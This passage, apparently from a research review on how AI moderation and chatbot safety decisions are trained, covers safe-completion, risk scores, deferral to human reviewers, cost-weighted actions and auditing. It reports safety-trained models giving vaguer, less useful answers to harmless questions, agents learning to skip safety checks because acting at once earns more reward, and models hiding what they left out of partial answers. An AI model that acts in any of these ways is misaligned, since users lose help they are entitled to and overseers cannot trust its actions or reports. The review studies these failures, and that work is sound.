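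*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts that kept the task the same but changed the apparent intent, and found other weaknesses. Some models that looked safe on average behaved differently after a small paraphrase, or gave abstract answers that were still unsafe, so leaving out operational detail doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Others didn't detect that a prompt called for limits, or didn't keep to those limits while writing.

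Safe-completion also covers only what a chatbot says. Nobody has shown that the same training can teach a model when to demote a post, put an email in the spam folder or pass a request to a weaker model.

### Rare disasters and average rewards

Reinforcement learning usually raises the average reward, and a high average can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose one style of full answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 but badly violates the policy one time in ten, earning zero reward when it does. Its average reward is 0.81, about double the 0.40 for a refusal with alternatives. Refusing would earn more only if over 56% of the full answers violated the policy. That threshold might be acceptable for rude jokes, but it would be absurd for requests about nerve gas.

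*TAP* (2026) measured this problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only talking. In about 10% of training episodes, acting at once caused harm that the agent could almost always have avoided by checking first. But checking took extra steps, so agents that acted at once received more reward on average. The agents rarely checked at the start of training, and as it went on they checked even less and became less safe.

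A large enough penalty can correct this. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) subtracted a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it broke a rule while completing a task. After training, the agents did more useful work and followed the rules better. In one pair of tasks, an agent made 9 outside requests under a strict limit and 17 under a looser one, with no violations. It had apparently learned to follow the limit rather than to be more cautious in general. But every violation carried the same penalty, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can learn that some violations are far worse than others.

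### How reward models score partial answers

Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and many developers use ready-made ones. If these give partial answers low scores, training will make partial answers rare, even if the developer wants the model to give them.

Zheng and colleagues tested five widely used reward models, plus GPT-4o as a judge, on the five kinds of reply from their user study. Of the four kinds of refusal, participants had liked partial compliance best, but the models often scored it lowest. When the prompt gave a harmful motive, several of the models ranked a bare refusal highest. The models also disagreed with one another. On prompts that sounded harmful, two of them ranked a full answer highest even when the stated motive was malicious.

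Zheng and colleagues suggest that these scores partly explain why chatbots seldom give partial answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a chatbot on the scores. The low scores may also be correct, since a good reward model should mark down partial answers that omit information without disclosing it, as these did. A fairer test would include partial answers that disclose what they omit. OpenAI's helpfulness score could reward such answers, since it gives credit for being open about a refusal.

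### A risk score that services can adjust

A company that wants to use several actions needs more than a verdict of safe or unsafe. Services also have different rules. For example, X allows consensual adult content if it's labeled, while some Reddit communities ban it.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to give each item a risk score from 0 to 100. A strict service can act on items scoring 20 or more, a moderate one on those scoring 40 or more, and a loose one on those scoring 60 or more.

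Most training data is labeled only safe or unsafe, so the researchers who built FlexGuard had a large language model score each item against a written guide with five levels of severity. To make the scores agree with the original labels, they rescaled them to 0–40 for safe items and 40–100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 50 became 20 for an item labeled safe and 70 for one labeled unsafe. FlexGuard first learned to imitate the language model's reasoning and the scores, and was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for naming the right category and giving a score close to the target.

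On 2,000 user prompts, FlexGuard averaged an F1 of 81.8 out of 100 across the three levels of strictness, compared with 77.3 for the best of the other systems. Its score also dropped less between the strict and loose settings, from 84.0 to 78.3, while Qwen3Guard, a classifier that gives verdicts instead of risk scores, dropped from 83.0 to 67.1. All the data was in English.

FlexGuard's score measures severity, so a 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm. A joke that is certainly rude and a vague message that might be a threat could get the same score but need different actions. Ding and colleagues also chose their best thresholds to maximize F1, which doesn't account for how bad each mistake is. A service would have to add estimates of how likely the content is to be harmful and how bad each mistake would be before it could use the score to choose among a label, a demotion and a block.

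### Learning when to ask a person

A model can also learn to choose human review. Chow's rule, described earlier, sends uncertain cases to a person, with a fixed penalty for each one sent. Learning to defer also accounts for which cases the person is good at.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "ask the expert" as one more output of the classifier, with its own penalty. Training the classifier and the choice to defer together lets the classifier concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. In an image-recognition test with only 2,000 training examples, the combined system was right 70% of the time, versus 62% for a system that trained two separate models and compared their confidence.

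Whether a model should send a post to a human reviewer also depends on how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) cites 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Their algorithm compares the expected harm from letting the AI decide with the delay that one more case would add to the queue. The same post might therefore go to a reviewer when few cases are waiting but not when many are. In simulations, this worked substantially better than ignoring the queue.

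### A recipe for the whole menu

Combining these methods might make it possible to train a model on all the actions in this comparison, but none of the studies has tested the full combination.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate harm and uncertainty | Adjustable severity scores; deferring when unsure | One model that reports probability, severity and the reason for its uncertainty |
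| Attach costs to each action | A method for training on costs, tested with deferral; a simulation with five moderation actions | Costs measured on real users, including senders and bystanders |
| Train on cases with reasons | Chatbot replies | Choices among labels, folders, demotion and fallback |
| Score choices by cost | Simulations and penalties for AI agents | A shared test covering feeds, inboxes and chatbots |

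The model should output separate estimates of the probability and severity of harm, because the expected-cost rule requires both. It should also distinguish uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the policy, as the system built by Bachar and colleagues did.

**Attaching costs.** Mozannar and Sontag's method can handle any list of actions. For each training case, it gives every action a weight equal to the cost it saves compared with the worst action. The costs from the earlier email example produce these weights:

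| Action | Weight if the email is a fraud | Weight if it is honest | Average if 40% of similar emails are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0 | 60 | 36.0 |
| Label | 40 | 58 | 50.8 |
| Folder | 90 | 45 | **63.0** |
| Block | 100 | 0 | 40.0 |

Training raises the model's output for each action in proportion to that action's weight. The folder, which has the lowest expected loss, ends up with the highest output. The model doesn't need to be given the 40%, because it learns this from how similar emails turned out. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the method finds the action with the lowest expected loss if the model is flexible enough and has enough data, but their experiments added only one action, deferral.

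Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, tested a wider range of actions on a simulated platform with 10,000 users. Their moderators could do nothing, send a warning, demote a post, remove it or ban its author. Two of the moderators chose actions by their predicted effects on harm, activity and engagement, with a penalty for responses out of proportion to the post. Their total losses, which measure how far the platform strayed from its targets, were 0.061 and 0.080. A simple rule that matched harsher actions to worse posts had a loss of 0.315. Removing every post above a fixed threshold had a loss of 0.645, worse than the 0.462 for no moderation, because it reduced activity and engagement.

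The two best moderators acted more often than the simple rule but more mildly. But the comparison favors them, since the loss measures what they were designed to control. The simulation also assumes that a warning makes a user's later posts 10% less harmful on average, and that this effect never fades. People tend to respond less to repeated warnings, so a real platform that relied on the same figure might warn too much.

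Training a model on the reasons for a refusal can help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on different parts of a refusal. Models trained only on the reasons, without a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", answered more of these harmless requests.

To teach a model to choose among the wider set of actions, a company could write groups of cases that differ in one fact. In one case, the property fund's email has a 40% chance of being a fraud and the recipient checks the spam folder every day, so the model should send the email there. In another, the recipient never opens that folder, so the model should label the email instead. If the fund is on the regulator's register, the probability of fraud falls and the email should go to the inbox. Each case would include the reason for its answer. Some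 cases would differ only in wording, to teach the model that wording alone shouldn't change the action. Anthropic took a similar approach when it narrowed Fable 5's classifier by describing harmless uses in more detail, but that classifier only decides whether to flag a request.

**Scoring by penalty.** Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the more accurate system can be the worse one. Suppose two filters each handle 1,000 emails, of which 100 are frauds. One delivers 30 frauds, blocks the other 70 and delivers every honest email. It makes 30 mistakes, for a total penalty of 3,000 using the values given earlier. The other filter delivers 2 frauds and sends 98 to the spam folder, along with 40 honest emails. It makes 42 mistakes, but its total penalty is only 1,780, including the harm from people who open frauds in the folder, so it is better for users despite being less accurate.

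### The mistakes nobody sees

A company can score a model's choices by their consequences only if it learns what those consequences were. If a spam filter deletes a legitimate email, the recipient can't reply to it or press "Not spam", so the filter's records show a deletion but no sign of a mistake. If the company retrains the filter on those records, it may be treating the filter's past decisions as correct.

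A system that defers to people has the same problem with the cases it handles itself. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that either answers a question or sends it to an expert. The system learns the correct answer only when it sends the question to an expert. Suppose the company lets the model answer alone if it is right at least 90% of the time, and the model is actually right 70% of the time. There is a 17% chance that the first five answers the experts check will all be right. The system would then estimate the model's accuracy at 100% and stop sending questions to experts, so it would get no more data to correct that estimate.

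The solution is to assume the lowest accuracy that is still consistent with the evidence. For a set of 50,000 questions, the formula gives an accuracy of only about 7% after five correct answers out of five, and it takes about 125 correct answers in a row to reach 90%. Experts therefore do many reviews early on and fewer later. The method was tested on mathematics and medical questions, where experts can settle the right answer more easily than they can settle whether a post is hateful.

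Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends some posts to reviewers because their answers will improve its later decisions. It lets only one such post wait in the queue at a time to avoid overloading the reviewers.

As with downranked posts, the simplest remedy is to audit a random sample. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement and sends the top share to human reviewers. The reviewers check tweets that may reach many people, but they never check a hateful tweet that the classifier scored low. In the simulation, three people review each tweet, each working through 100 tweets an hour for $20, so each tweet costs 60 cents to review. At that price, a company could audit 1,000 randomly chosen tweets for $600. It should sample both the posts it restricted and those it left alone.

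Appeals take less work than reviewing a random sample because the people affected find the mistakes. They help correct individual decisions and reveal new kinds of error, but they can't replace a random sample, since a persistent spammer may appeal more often than a busy charity.

Reviewers can't always tell from a message whether it was harmful. A service can learn more by exempting a small random sample from its usual action. Suppose a filter flags 50,000 emails a day as fraudulent, and the service delivers a random 1% of them, or 500, as a test instead of blocking them. If 40 turn out to be legitimate, the service can estimate that the filter wrongly flags about 4,000 emails a day, with a likely range of 2,800 to 5,200. But the test also delivers 460 fraudulent emails to people who didn't agree to take part in it.

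That is hard to justify if any of them could lose their savings. The service could put the test emails in the spam folder instead, which would reduce the harm, but fewer people would see them and respond. It could also limit the test to mild harms and borderline scores, ask for volunteers, and compensate anyone who loses money. For the worst content, such as instructions for a weapon, it should rely on expert reviewers and never release a sample. Human audits also reduce privacy, because someone has to read other people's mail.

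A chatbot company can have experts assess a refused request without answering it. The experts can judge whether the requested information was dangerous, but they usually can't tell whether the person asking intended harm. Answering the request wouldn't tell them either, because the company seldom learns what someone did with an answer.

### How the training can go wrong

A model may learn to choose the middle action whenever it is unsure, because that action looks safe to human graders. The reward in safe-completion training, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, can encourage this. Suppose a model could give a harmless biology question a full answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 or a vague one with a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a perfect safety score of 1. If the safety model is slightly too strict and gives the full answer a safety score of 0.6, the full answer earns a reward of 0.54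 and the vague one earns 0.60. Training then favors the vague answer, so students get worse answers even though the refusal rate stays at zero.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) observed a loss of this kind in *Who Pays More for Safety?* They compared four open models with copies from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, asking both versions harmless questions that sounded sensitive. On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the difference in helpfulness between the versions. The safety-trained models often answered but gave fewer practical steps and covered less. To catch this, a company has to compare the content of answers to harmless questions and track how often the model picks each action in each field.

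Training a model to please users creates the opposite risk. If a company used satisfaction ratings like those in Zheng and colleagues' study as its helpfulness score, only the safety score would keep the model from answering everything in full. Such ratings can also reward partial answers in which the model hides what it left out. A company can counter this by having a grader compare each partial answer with a complete one and lowering the reward if the model hid a gap it left for safety reasons.

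Models can also treat groups of people differently. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on tweets that people had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. For a simulated expert, the gap was 3 points. Combining the two by comparing their confidence widened the gap to 45 points, and Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not do significantly better. Adding a fair reviewer can therefore make a system less fair, presumably because the system sends the reviewer the wrong cases.

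The effects of safety training also vary by language. Yoon and colleagues found that it generally reduced helpfulness more in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English, and often gave weaker protection in those languages. But in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

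No single correction will suit every model, so a company has to test its own model with matched cases in each language and dialect, and report the penalty for mistakes separately for each group. An average penalty of 10 per message could mean 10 for everyone, or 8 for 90% of users and 28 for the rest.
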